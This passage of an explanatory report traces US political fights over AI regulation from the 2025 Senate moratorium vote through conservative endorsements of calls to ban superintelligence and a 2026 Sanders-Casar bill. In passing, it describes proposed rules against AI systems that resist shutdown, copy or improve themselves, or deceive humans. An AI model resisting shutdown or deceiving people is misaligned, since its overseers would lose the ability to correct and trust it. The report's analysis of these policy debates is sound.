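The rewrite drew a new objection from Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, who argued that a loophole put at risk all $42 billion of BEAD, the federal programme that pays for rural internet access. Republicans from rural states had reason to worry about this regardless of their views on AI. Axios (2025) reported that Cruz's Republican opponents objected to the threat to these grants and to the loss of AI laws their own states had passed.

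### A compromise that lasted a day

Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, was the most prominent of those opponents. Her state had passed the ELVIS Act, which protects musicians from AI imitations of their voices. But she had earlier suggested a two-year pause on state AI laws, which Cruz dismissed, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation.

On Sunday 29 June, Senators Blackburn and Cruz agreed to a five-year ban, with exemptions for state laws on child safety and on the use of a person's voice or likeness. Blackburn agreed partly because she thought the deal would help her Kids Online Safety Act get through Cruz's committee, according to a Politico report cited in Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?*

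The exemptions protected a state law only if it did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. That night LawAI, a research group on law and AI, published an analysis arguing that the text might not protect the laws Blackburn cared about. A rule for chatbots that talk to children is meant to burden AI systems, so a company could argue in court that the exemption did not apply. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation warned that even the ELVIS Act might be blocked.

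Republican leaders still appeared to have the votes on Monday morning. At 8 a.m. Mike Davis, a lawyer who runs the conservative advocacy group Article III Project, called Bannon and asked for the first hour of *War Room*. Bannon had considered the matter closed because Blackburn had accepted the deal. Davis told him the compromise was worse than the original, then went on air to attack it. Afterwards Bannon called Blackburn and promised his audience would stand by her if she withdrew from the deal.

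Around 6 p.m. Bannon announced that Blackburn no longer supported Cruz's text. Blackburn confirmed it two hours later, saying that the text "could allow Big Tech to continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives". At 9 p.m. she filed an amendment to delete the ban, with Cantwell as co-sponsor. Susan Collins of Maine, a moderate Republican, and Ed Markey, a Democrat from Massachusetts, joined them.

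Supporters of the ban now needed public support from Trump, who had reportedly approved the five-year deal. Cruz later told the Senate that the president had called it "a terrific agreement". Lobbyists heard that Trump would make a statement at 1 a.m., which would have pressured loyal Republicans to vote for the ban, but he made none. Shortly after 4 a.m. on Tuesday 1 July, the Senate adopted Blackburn's amendment to remove the ban, with only Thom Tillis, a Republican from North Carolina, voting against. Trump signed the bill without the ban on 4 July.

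People who followed the night closely disagree about what changed Blackburn's mind. Republican staff and technology lobbyists told Nguyen that Bannon and Davis were entirely responsible, and Jason Van Beek of the Future of Life Institute broadly accepted the two men's account. But Bannon and Davis had an interest in claiming credit, and Blackburn's spokesperson disputed that Bannon had persuaded her. Transformer gives more weight to LawAI's analysis, which advocacy groups passed to Senate leaders on Monday. Both explanations may be right, since the analysis gave Blackburn a reason to leave a deal she had defended in public, and *War Room* gave her political cover.

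### Who applied the pressure

Davis gave opponents a slogan by calling the ban an "AI amnesty" for "trillion-dollar Big Tech monopolists". Conservatives had long used the word "amnesty" to attack leniency for illegal immigrants. He said that 3,000 listeners contacted their senators 9,000 times. He told the Associated Press that he had texted Trump and advised him to stay neutral, despite pressure from David Sacks, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Cruz (*How a GOP rift over tech regulation doomed a ban*). By Monday the phrase had spread beyond the right. The Tech Oversight Project, a watchdog group, used it in a statement accusing Republicans of a "giveaway to Big Tech".

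Seventeen Republican governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, wrote to congressional leaders on 27 June. The Republican governors (2025) praised the rest of the bill and supported Trump's "vision of American AI dominance", but objected that the ban would undo state laws on copyright, sexually explicit fakes and telling people when they are dealing with AI. Although they predicted that AI would change how Americans live in "profound and fundamental ways", the danger they named was "misuse" rather than loss of control.

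Forty state and territorial attorneys general had objected earlier, in a joint letter to Congress in May. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote* and Inside Privacy both give this figure. Blackburn (2025), in *On AI, Congress Just Provided a Huge Win*, and Nguyen give 37, probably because they leave out the three signatories from American Samoa, Puerto Rico and the Virgin Islands. Fox Rothschild (2025) reported that six Democratic attorneys general wrote again on 23 June, but all six had already signed the May letter.

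Jonathan Skrmetti, Tennessee's Republican attorney general, gave Senator Marsha Blackburn a reason to hesitate three days before she made her deal with Cruz. He said the ban's broad definitions still put the ELVIS Act and the state's privacy law at risk. He also wanted to keep Tennessee's ability to deal with "as-yet unknown future challenges from AI". Loss of control could be one of those challenges, but he did not mention it.

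Parents who had lost children to online harms also wrote to Congress. One was Megan Garcia of Florida, who has sued the maker of a chatbot that she says drove her 14-year-old son to kill himself. She called the ban a licence to sell dangerous products "with no rules and no accountability".

Daniel Cochrane of the conservative Heritage Foundation attacked the ban on 6 June in *Federal AI power grab could end state protections for kids and workers*, and the liberal Center for American Progress also opposed it. In the Senate, the Democrat Jeff Merkley called it "quite shocking" that Republicans would ban state rules without offering any plan of their own, according to the Congressional Record's *AI Civil Rights Act* (2025). Cantwell called the compromise "Section 230 on steroids", meaning a liability shield for technology companies even broader than Section 230, as Andrews reported in *US Senate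 abandons proposed state AI law moratorium as compromise falls through*.

Groups that worry about advanced AI also worked on the campaign. Transformer credits Encode, Americans for Responsible Innovation and LawAI with building the coalition that made Blackburn's reversal possible. Their public arguments were rarely about advanced AI. For example, a spokesman for Americans for Responsible Innovation talked about states' rights, jobs and online safety in The Texas Tribune's *Ted Cruz wants to stop states from regulating AI* (2025).

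The Alliance for Secure AI, a nonprofit run by the Republican strategist Brendan Steinhauser, was an exception. It prepared advertisements for Fox News streaming and Newsmax that recalled earlier warnings by conservative politicians about superhuman AI "going rogue". Cruz had given such warnings.

Anthropic lobbied against the ban too, and Amodei criticised it in *The New York Times*. According to Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues*, this annoyed the White House.

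### The reasons they gave

The table sorts the reasons that the main opponents gave in public during June and early July 2025.

| Opponent | States' rights | Children | Creators | Censorship of conservatives | Corporate power | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greene | Yes, her main reason | No | No | No | No | Yes, briefly |
| Blackburn | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Republican governors | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Only Sanders, after the vote | No |
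| Skremetti | Yes | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Davis | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Bannon | Yes | No | No | No | Yes, his main reason | No |
| Garcia | No | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |
| Cantwell and Markey | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Alliance for Secure AI | Yes | No | No | No | No | Yes |

Loss of control appears in two of the ten rows, and in Greene's it came second to federalism. Bannon's row is the surprising one, because he elsewhere describes AI as a change that nobody can reverse, but in this fight he objected to who was in charge. After the vote he told Nguyen that he was not against AI, only against "a completely unregulated AI driven by four people", meaning Altman, Musk, Amodei and Sacks.

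On 30 June, Cantwell's office collected objections to the compromise from 13 organisations and coalitions in the Senate Commerce Committee's *What Others Are Saying About the Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment*. The objectors included dockworkers who feared automation, road-safety campaigners concerned about driverless cars and a ministry of the United Church of Christ. Child safety was the most common subject. None of the 13 mentioned AI that people cannot control. A Democratic senator's staff chose these statements to win votes, so the selection shows which arguments they expected to work.

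Blackburn decided the outcome, and her article of 7 July is better evidence of what mattered to her. She listed copyright infringement, stolen voices and sexual images of children. Her closest example to a dangerous machine was a North Dakota law against using AI-powered robots and drones to stalk people, and that law punishes the person who sends the robot. She would let Congress override the states if it passed three federal laws, none of which would make an AI system easier to stop: the Kids Online Safety Act, the NO FAKES Act (to protect people's likenesses) and a privacy law.

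Both sides used the argument about censorship. Davis said that technology companies wanted freedom to "cancel conservatives". Cruz said that the ban would deny the left "a backdoor to push their woke social agenda through AI regulation", in a statement published in Route Fifty's *Senate overwhelmingly passes amendment removing state AI moratorium* (2025). A Republican worried about biased AI could reasonably have voted either way, depending on whether they feared California's legislators or Google's managers more. Thierer thought hostility to large technology companies decided the outcome, and told the Associated Press that it was "the differentiating factor".

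In *How MAGA learned to love AI safety*, Woolf interviews Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, about her campaign against the ban. Paxton had just helped to pass child-protection laws that she believed the ban would undo, and her legislature would not meet again in regular session for two years. "I just think it's really important that we don't beta-test on our kids", she said. Woolf's title suggests that Trump's supporters had adopted the concerns of AI safety researchers, which goes further than this evidence supports.

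### Whether the vote needed fear of AI escaping control

Republicans held 53 Senate seats and Democrats 47. Opponents of the ban needed 51 votes to remove it, because an amendment fails on a tie. If every Democrat voted for removal, four Republicans would be enough. Blackburn, Josh Hawley and Rand Paul of Kentucky brought the total to 50, and Collins made it 51. Ron Johnson of Wisconsin, whom The Texas Tribune had listed among the ban's most ardent opponents, would have made it 52.

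The ban would have been defeated even if nobody had raised loss of control. Of these five Republicans, Hawley is the most likely to have had it in mind, since he later sponsored a bill that defined it. Without him, there would still have been 51 votes against the ban. Blackburn would still have objected over children and musicians, and the governors would still have defended their laws. Greene's vote mattered only if the ban went back to the House, and states' rights were reason enough for her to threaten to vote no.

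It is harder to say the same of the organisations. Some of the people who wrote the legal analysis and held the coalition together entered politics because they feared advanced AI, even if they talked to senators about children. Children's groups might have found the loophole on their own, and Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, was attacking the revised text by Monday. But opponents had about a day to discredit the compromise, and a slower response could have come after the vote. Concern about loss of control may therefore have helped defeat the ban by motivating some of the people who worked against it, without persuading any senator.

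That July, Transformer claimed that a moratorium limited to laws on extreme risk would have passed. It gave the example of SB 1047, the California bill on catastrophic harm that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. Blackburn's conduct supports the claim. She accepted a ban on all other state AI laws as long as she believed that laws protecting children and artists were exempt, and she withdrew from the deal when she found that they might not be. Her deal would still have blocked any law modeled on SB 1047.

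### Why 99 to 1 overstates the agreement

On Monday morning a majority of senators seemed ready to pass the five-year ban, but by Tuesday only one supported it. Cruz, who had written the Senate's version, voted to delete it, although he said the deal would have "passed easily" if Blackburn had kept to it. He blamed China, Newsom and "radical left-wing groups", but did not mention the Republican governors who had opposed him.

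Nothing that happened overnight could have changed more than 40 senators' views on AI. Once Blackburn and Collins had joined the Democrats, the ban was probably lost, and Republicans who voted to keep it would have publicly opposed their governors and *War Room*'s listeners for no gain. Trump had stayed silent, so such a vote would not even have counted as loyalty to him. The senators had also been voting for most of a day and night, and an overwhelming vote against the ban let those who had been leaning towards keeping it hide that.

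Tillis is a poor guide to how many senators supported the ban. He opposed Trump's wider bill and had just announced his retirement, which he said gave him "pure freedom to call balls and strikes as I see fit", the Daily Caller News Foundation reported. The split before the collapse is a better estimate, when four or five Republicans were firmly against the ban and most of the others were prepared to accept it. A few more were uneasy. John Cornyn of Texas was concerned about what would happen to his state's new AI law, and Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade* named Kevin Cramer of North Dakota and Rick Scott of Florida.

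Republican leaders' behaviour over the following months shows that the tally was not a consensus, although Blackburn and Markey described it as one. Within days, Brett Guthrie, the Kentucky Republican who chaired the House committee responsible for the ban, said that "we're still gonna work it".

### The defence bill and the December order

Republican leaders and the White House tried again to pass the ban in November 2025, this time through the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. The president, who had stayed quiet in July, now openly pushed for the ban. UnHerd (2025) listed Bannon, Hawley, Paul, Sanders and Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida among the ban's opponents on the right. Greene, by then planning to leave Congress, wrote that states must keep the right to make laws "on AI and anything else", according to Weigel. Congressional leaders left the ban out of the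 defence bill.

Trump then acted without Congress, signing Executive Order 14365 on 11 December. It told the attorney general to set up a task force whose "sole responsibility" would be to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of the BEAD broadband money, a penalty similar to the one Cruz had tried to impose by statute. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the policy depended on winning lawsuits and on states giving way to avoid them. Alan Butler, who heads the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), wrote that the president had no authority to "eliminate" state laws, in an article that Broadband Breakfast quotes in *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

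DeSantis had made the same point shortly before Trump signed. Bannon also continued his opposition, but now directed it at the president's advisers. In a January interview for Mitchell's *Inside 'the Most Brutal Fight in Washington'* (2026), he called the argument over AI "by far the most brutal fight in Washington". Mitchell later told his audience that three conservative coalitions had united against the technology investors who wanted faster development. The Daily Signal's summary lists the populists' priorities as jobs and rebuilding American manufacturing.

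Davis had become more open to a deal. In December he said on *War Room* that the technology companies had first sought "total amnesty", and that the federal framework then under discussion rejected it, according to South Shore Press' *AI Rules Must Cover the Four Cs*. Davis would accept preemption if it protected the four Cs, which were children, creators, conservatives and communities. This list added local communities to the concerns that had defeated the moratorium, but it still did not include loss of control.

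### Preemption in 2026

The White House published its framework on 20 March 2026 and asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". Its critics on the right, including Bannon, Steinhauser and the conservative activist Amy Kremer, responded with the May letter asking Trump to have powerful models vetted. Axios reported that most White House officials still wanted light regulation and an end to most state AI laws. Even those who supported testing had retreated from government approval of models. The letter made the dangers of advanced AI more prominent than they had been in the moratorium fight. It also changed what these populists were asking for, from leaving AI to the states to requiring a federal licence.

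In June, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have suspended state laws on AI development for three years and required audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported that unions, consumer groups and House Democrats quickly rejected it. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group complained it did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI". So the early opposition that drew attention came largely from outside the right.

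The administration meanwhile looked for ways around Congress. The Justice Department and Musk's company xAI sued over Colorado's AI Act, a broad law from 2024. Colorado replaced it in May 2026, before any court had ruled, with a version that relies on notices to the public. EPIC said the change removed "many important safety and testing requirements". On 1 July the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer-protection law, asked for comments on a statement that federal rules already override laws like Colorado's where the two conflict. EPIC replied that the commission had no such power. The Colorado case suggests that the threat of a lawsuit can weaken a state law even if the lawsuit's legal theory is doubtful.

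Obernolte and Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the leading bill as of early December. It would stop states from placing new obligations on AI developers to disclose risks, undergo outside audits or report incidents. States could still protect minors, enforce laws that apply to everyone and regulate companies that use AI. These exemptions would satisfy much of the 2025 coalition. But the bill would override the state rules most relevant to loss of control, because those rules concern what developers know about their most powerful systems and whether anyone else may check.

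This resembles the narrow ban that Transformer expected to pass, except that the bill would replace the state requirements with federal ones. Later, on 19 November, Trahan called for "floor preemption", which works like the federal minimum wage. States could set stricter requirements for developers than Congress does, but not weaker ones.

Most companies that want preemption want it to get a single set of rules, which a federal floor would not give them. Somebody would also have to decide whether a given state law was "more protective" than the federal one, which Broadband Breakfast lists among the open questions about the bill. Congress will take up those questions in January under Democratic control of both chambers, according to Smith's *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (2026).

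## Conservative signatures on calls to prohibit superintelligence

Most opponents of the moratorium had argued about children, musicians and the powers of the states. The Future of Life Institute's Statement on Superintelligence dealt directly with loss of control, calling for a ban on building superintelligence until scientists agree that people can control it. A few prominent conservatives, including Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, signed it on 22 October 2025, less than four months after the Senate vote. In March 2026, Bannon and Beck also endorsed the longer Pro-Human AI Declaration, which repeats the demand. The institute has not named a sitting Republican member of Congress among the supporters of either document.

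### One sentence and two conditions

The statement makes its demand in one 30-word sentence. The signatories want "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", according to *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), the institute's own account of the launch. They would lift the prohibition only once most scientists agreed that developers could build superintelligence "safely and controllably" and there was "strong public buy-in".

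Because one of the conditions is about control, a signature is better evidence of concern about loss of control than most of what populists say on air. It is not conclusive, because someone who cared only about jobs could have signed in good faith. A short preamble lists the worries behind the demand, ranging from economic obsolescence and lost civil liberties to national security and human extinction.

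The institute also gave two definitions of superintelligence. The preamble, which CBS News' *Many big names in group of unlikely allies seeking ban* quotes, defines it as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". In the launch announcement, AI only has to outperform all humans at "most" such tasks. A system that beat everyone at mathematics, programming and law but could not run a company might meet only the looser definition.

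The signatories also did not say who would decide that scientists had reached a consensus, or whether a poll, an election or a vote in Congress would show public buy-in. They proposed no inspections or penalties, and did not say whether the United States should stop if China did not.

Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in Trump's White House earlier that year, thought these gaps made the statement counterproductive. He reasoned that a ban in one country would fail because somebody else would build the system, so a real ban would need a worldwide body to enforce it. He thought that body's enormous, unchecked power would be worse than the danger it was meant to prevent. He also could not see how existing research could continue under a rule that required proof of safety first. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, agreed with Ball and called the statement a "Stop AI" letter. The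 blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who signed the statement, collected the debate in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*.

Max Tegmark, the institute's president, replied that campaigners had demanded an end to child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball answered that rules on child labour are far easier to enforce. The writer Scott Alexander, another defender, argued that even a vague statement of values lets people discover how many others share them, and that they can work out a plan afterwards. Mowshowitz read the demand as covering only work with a substantial chance of producing superintelligence, which would let ordinary AI development go on much as before.

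Ball was right that nobody could enforce the sentence as written, but a more precise text would probably have had fewer signatories. The sentence does not mention China, so people who disagree about China could sign it. Tristan Harris, a critic of the technology industry who signed, argued that the United States and China could reach an agreement on superintelligence. Bannon, who also signed, wants to cut China off from American AI altogether.

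### The conservatives who signed and the officials who did not

Four conservative or evangelical figures stood out among the October signatories: Bannon; Beck; Johnnie Moore, the evangelical leader who had co-written the May 2025 letter to Trump; and Walter Kim, president of the National Association of Evangelicals. CBS News reported that the organisers had included Bannon and Beck to appeal to Trump's movement. Dastin, in *US right-wing media figures, tech pioneers call for superintelligent AI ban*, wrote that Bannon's support might reflect growing unease on the populist right. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* presented the statement and a poll released with it as evidence of strong concern among the religious right, but the support of two evangelical leaders is not enough to show that. Transformer disclosed that the institute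 gives money to its publisher.

Moore's comment on the statement repeats, word for word, his letter's rejection of smarter-than-human machines that nobody can control. In May he had asked only for an advisory council, but by October he was calling the creation of such machines "unacceptably dangerous and immoral" and wanted a ban. The shared wording suggests that he or the institute reused a draft, though it does not show who wrote it first.

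Don Beyer, a Democratic representative from Virginia, was a sitting member of Congress when he signed. Gizmodo's *Prince Harry and Steve Bannon Join Forces Against Superintelligence Development* mentioned only former congressmen, from both parties, and the Future of Life Institute's newsletter *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence* counted seven of them. Neither named Beyer, so the absence of a sitting Republican from both does not prove that none signed. But the institute was courting Trump's movement and would surely have advertised one. A Republican state legislator could be among the almost 65,000 people who had signed by then, since anyone could sign online.

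The institute may not have asked many Republican legislators, or the legislators may have shared Ball's objections. Some may also have wanted to avoid a quarrel with the White House. Michael Kratsios, who ran its science and technology office, had recently dismissed talk of "existential risk" from AI. A week before the launch, David Sacks had accused an Anthropic executive of "fear-mongering".

Signing was riskier for some people than for others. Bannon and Beck own their platforms, and their audiences like criticism of Silicon Valley. A Republican senator has to worry about the president's endorsement in the next primary. A signature shows that someone will publicly support a demand, but not that the demand is one of their main concerns or that they would give up money, office or Trump's favour for it. Moore's signature may be stronger evidence of commitment than Bannon's, because an evangelical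 leader who advises a president depends on access to him.

### Thirty-three principles agreed in New Orleans

In early January 2026, about 90 people met in secret at a Marriott hotel in New Orleans. None knew who else had been invited until they walked into the room, according to a Verge report excerpted in the Institute for Family Studies' *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (2026). They included church leaders, conservative academics, trade unionists, pro-Trump commentators, and progressives who had once recruited Bernie Sanders to run for president. Emilia Javorsky of the Future of Life Institute said the organisers had deliberately left out industry leaders such as Sam Altman and Elon Musk, according to Ground News' *Future of Life Institute Releases Pro-Human AI Declaration*.

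The institute published the declaration on 4 March. Hardin (2026) reported in *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* that participants wrote it over several workshops before the coalition ratified it in New Orleans. The declaration has 33 principles under five headings: human control, concentration of power, protection of human experience, liberty, and the responsibility of companies.

About a fifth of the principles in *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) deal directly with loss of control. One repeats the October statement's demand, with the same two conditions. Others would require an off-switch for powerful systems and independent review of highly autonomous ones before they are developed. Developers would also have to avoid designs that let a system copy itself, improve itself without human involvement, or resist shutdown. These design restrictions are more specific than anything in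 the October statement, and they cover the same capabilities Joe Allen warned about in 2023.

The remaining principles cover most of populists' other complaints about AI. They include bans on monopolies and bailouts, protection for children, labels for AI-generated content, freedom of speech and religion, and criminal penalties for executives in some cases. Another would deny AI legal personhood, which Beck had proposed doing by constitutional amendment in December. The preamble attacks an "influential fringe" that wants to alter or replace humanity, which will have pleased opponents of transhumanism.

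This breadth brought in more conservatives but made each endorsement harder to interpret. Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies welcomed the principles as a defence of families and workers against a "transhumanist project". He did not mention the off-switch, though he may also care about it. One endorser, the Project Liberty Institute, said in a published note that some provisions on liability and competition needed more work. Others presumably had private reservations.

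Bannon, Beck, Moore and Kim all supported both texts. Among the other conservative and religious endorsers of the declaration were:

- Ryan Anderson and Clare Morell of the Ethics and Public Policy Center, a conservative think tank
- Kelly Monroe Kullberg of the American Association of Evangelicals
- Joe Allen, for a group called Humans First
- Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI
- Jeff Denham, a Republican who represented a California district in the House until 2019

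The declaration's main advance on the October statement is that organisations also signed it. They include the Institute for Family Studies, Moore's Congress of Christian Leaders, Humans First, the Alliance for Secure AI and the Catholic magazine *New Polity*. An organisation usually has to satisfy a board and donors before it takes a position, and these agreed to appear beside the American Federation of Teachers, a union that many conservatives despise. Anderson and Kim, however, signed only as individuals, not on behalf of their organisations.

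By May 2026, still no sitting Republican legislator had signed. Nor had the Heritage Foundation or Mike Davis's Article III Project, which had both attacked the moratorium. The total number of names means little because anyone could sign. The endorsers included a 12-year-old boy worried about the future of the species and a German network that studies extraterrestrial intelligence.

Republican officials were willing to work with the institute on other subjects. Five days after the declaration appeared, the institute announced that Governor Ron DeSantis had directed Florida's agencies to join it in training crisis counsellors and collecting reports of harm from AI companions. This did not require DeSantis to take a position on superintelligence. His decision suggests that, at least in Florida, the institute's reputation did not keep Republicans from signing.

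### Who organised and paid for the coalition

The Future of Life Institute organized almost all of these efforts. It launched the October statement, brought people to New Orleans, and published the declaration. Dastin reported that Musk and Jaan Tallinn, an investor and early Skype employee, supported the institute in its first years after 2014. Musk signed its 2023 letter asking for a pause but did not sign in 2025. Tegmark told CBS News that he had written to the heads of all major American AI developers without expecting them to sign. He wanted to "stigmatize the race to superintelligence" until the government stepped in.

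In February 2026 the institute started an advertising campaign, Protect What's Human, with a budget of up to $8 million. It ran in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina, all of which had Senate elections that year.

Two of the groups behind the declaration were well placed to recruit on the right. The Alliance for Secure AI had already advertised to conservative viewers during the moratorium fight, and Humans First had Allen, whom *War Room*'s audience knew well.

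Other money went to video creators. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* described an eight-week fellowship in Berkeley, California, for experienced creators, who had to devote 60% of their output during that time to AI's effects on society, which could mean lost jobs or catastrophe. The Future of Life Institute had funded 30 media projects and planned to spend $100,000 a month. ControlAI, a British nonprofit that wants to stop superintelligence, paid for a YouTube collaboration that drew 1.6 million views, while the videos on its own channel had drawn about 8,000 in total. Most of this effort targeted science and technology audiences, not conservatives.

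### The charge that donors manufactured the concern

Sacks believes that this kind of spending explains why Americans distrust AI. *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) reported that in November 2025, while still Trump's AI adviser, he blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" that he said had spent $1 billion. He relied on Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who has mapped hundreds of groups that want strict rules or a halt to advanced AI. She traced much of their money to a few donors linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good. The donors included Tallinn, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, the Ethereum creator Vitalik Buterin and Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX. She concluded that the movement was "top down" and had no real grassroots support.

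As evidence that the money had changed opinion, Sacks cited a poll in which 83% of Chinese respondents thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39% of Americans.

Super PACs backed by Meta, OpenAI and technology investors allied with Trump have also accused the "doomers" of wanting rules that would favour Anthropic, which took early investment from Moskovitz and Tallinn. Sacks later started his own AI super PAC.

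Moskovitz's organisation Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, responded that it supported "thoughtful nonpartisan work" and that leaders in both parties shared its view of the risks. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs rather than the dangers that preoccupy the billionaires. He added that rich people's belief in a risk does not make it less serious.

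Mowshowitz, one of the signatories, had already called an earlier version of Sacks's theory one of his "hallucinations" in *In which I make the mistake of fully covering an episode*, which is an insult rather than an argument. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who also signed in October, gave a more useful reply to the claim about motive. He told The Philadelphia Inquirer that campaigners were not raising the alarm to help AI companies, but admitted that many risked being "too cozy" with the companies and too reluctant to propose anything that would hurt them. A prohibition would hurt Anthropic as much as its competitors.

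Sacks is right about the donors, but his evidence does not show that they changed public opinion. China and the United States differ in their politics, media and recent economic growth, any of which could explain the gap in the poll. He would need to show that Americans became more worried as spending rose, or that people who saw the funded material became more worried than people who did not. The timing also weakens his argument, because according to the Inquirer, the donors tried to persuade elite institutions for most of the past decade and only recently began trying to reach the general public. The $1 billion also includes money for studying the risk, not just publicity. The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists who work on AI safety, found that the public ranks existential risk last among its concerns about AI, so if the donors were trying to spread fear of extinction,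 they had little success.

The accusation is stronger when applied to the conservative signatures. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the institute, said the declaration would guide "a powerful and growing movement of ordinary Americans", but the people who ratified it were invited guests at a secret meeting in a hotel. Without the institute, Bannon and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser, would probably never have signed the same document. But Allen and Beck had been warning about AI for years, and Bannon was doing so on his podcast months before the statement. The institute used its money and contacts to turn views they already held into a joint demand. Its influence on the views of endorsers with no earlier record of concern about loss of control is harder to rule out.

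### Bernie Sanders's permanent ban

On 3 September 2026 Senator Sanders and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced a bill to ban superintelligence. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* described Sanders as the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban. Sanders and Casar released the bill on 23 September, eleven months after the institute's statement.

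The Sanders-Casar bill goes well beyond what Bannon and Beck signed. It would ban superintelligence permanently, with no conditions for lifting the ban. Developers of advanced AI would also have to stop work until a new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders. Individuals who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies a "corporate death penalty". Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reported that the bill would also ban systems with "precursor" abilities, such as deceiving humans or modifying their own functions.

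The bill's definition is also broader than the institute's, which requires a system to beat all humans. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, according to Sanders and Casar's summary, covers any system that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could easily be modified to do so. Read literally, the bill might ban a product already on sale. On the day of the announcement, OpenAI released Astra, a model that the company's president said might qualify as artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that equals humans at most mental work.

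| | Statement on Superintelligence | Pro-Human AI Declaration | Sanders and Casar's bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems to ban | AI that outperforms all humans at most or nearly all cognitive tasks | Superintelligence, with no definition | AI that matches or exceeds humans at a broad range of tasks, or could disempower humanity |
| Length of ban | Until scientists agree it is safe and the public accepts it | The same | Permanent |
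| Other advanced AI | No limits | Off-switches, independent review and limits on design | A pause until a new department writes rules |
| Penalties | None | Criminal penalties for some executives | Up to 20 years in prison; a "corporate death penalty" |
| Main conservative supporters | Bannon, Beck, Moore, Kim | The same four, with Anderson, Toscano, Allen, Steinhauser and several groups | None among the supporters named at its release |

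Like Bannon, Sanders combines a complaint about corporate power with a fear of losing control of AI. In one statement, he blamed "Big Tech oligarchs" and warned of machines that humanity could not control. They also agree on some policy. Bannon had asked Trump in May for testing and approval of powerful models before release, and Sanders's proposed department would have to approve advanced systems before deployment.

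Sanders and Bannon appeared on the same stage in Washington on 15 September, at the Pro-Human Assembly, which the institute organised. Sanders said that regulating AI was neither progressive nor conservative but "as American as apple pie". Bannon said that Americans would no longer be "supplicants to the oligarchs". *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit* (Curi, 2026) reports that they disagreed about China. Sanders wanted Trump to negotiate a treaty with President Xi Jinping to pause advanced AI. Bannon wanted to "quarantine" the whole AI industry from the Chinese Communist Party, starting with a ban on chip sales, before turning to domestic rules.

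This difference is serious because Sanders's plan depends on Chinese cooperation. His bill would make an international ban on superintelligence the official aim of American foreign policy. A quarantine might slow China, but it would give Beijing little reason to accept limits. If China continued, Americans who feared losing the race would have a strong argument against stopping.

The Associated Press, in Fortune's *'It doesn't take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), considered the bill unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress. The supporters the article named were employees of AI companies, including a safety researcher at OpenAI and an engineer at Google DeepMind.

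Steinhauser had endorsed the declaration, including its call for a prohibition. When Sanders and Casar proposed a ban, he said they "deserve credit for taking superintelligence seriously", but that his group wanted "a more measured approach". These positions were consistent, since the bill is much broader than the declaration and its ban is permanent. But he had found it easier to support a general demand than a law with prison sentences. On China, he was closer to Sanders than to Bannon. Three weeks earlier, he had urged Trump and Xi to reach an "enforceable, verifiable" deal to end the competition over AI.

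## Bills and formal acts by Republican legislators

By October 2026, at least four Republicans in Congress had put their names to bills that deal with loss of control: Senators Josh Hawley, Marsha Blackburn and John Kennedy, and Representative Nathaniel Moran of Texas. The Future of Life Institute never named a sitting Republican member of Congress among the supporters of a ban on superintelligence. Sponsoring a bill commits a legislator to more than signing a statement does, since lobbyists, donors and the White House can read the text and object to particular clauses. But a sponsor still risks fairly little, because members introduce thousands of bills in each two-year Congress and pass only a few hundred. A sponsor's later actions are better evidence of commitment, especially demanding a vote that party leaders do not want.

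### Hawley and Blumenthal's testing programme

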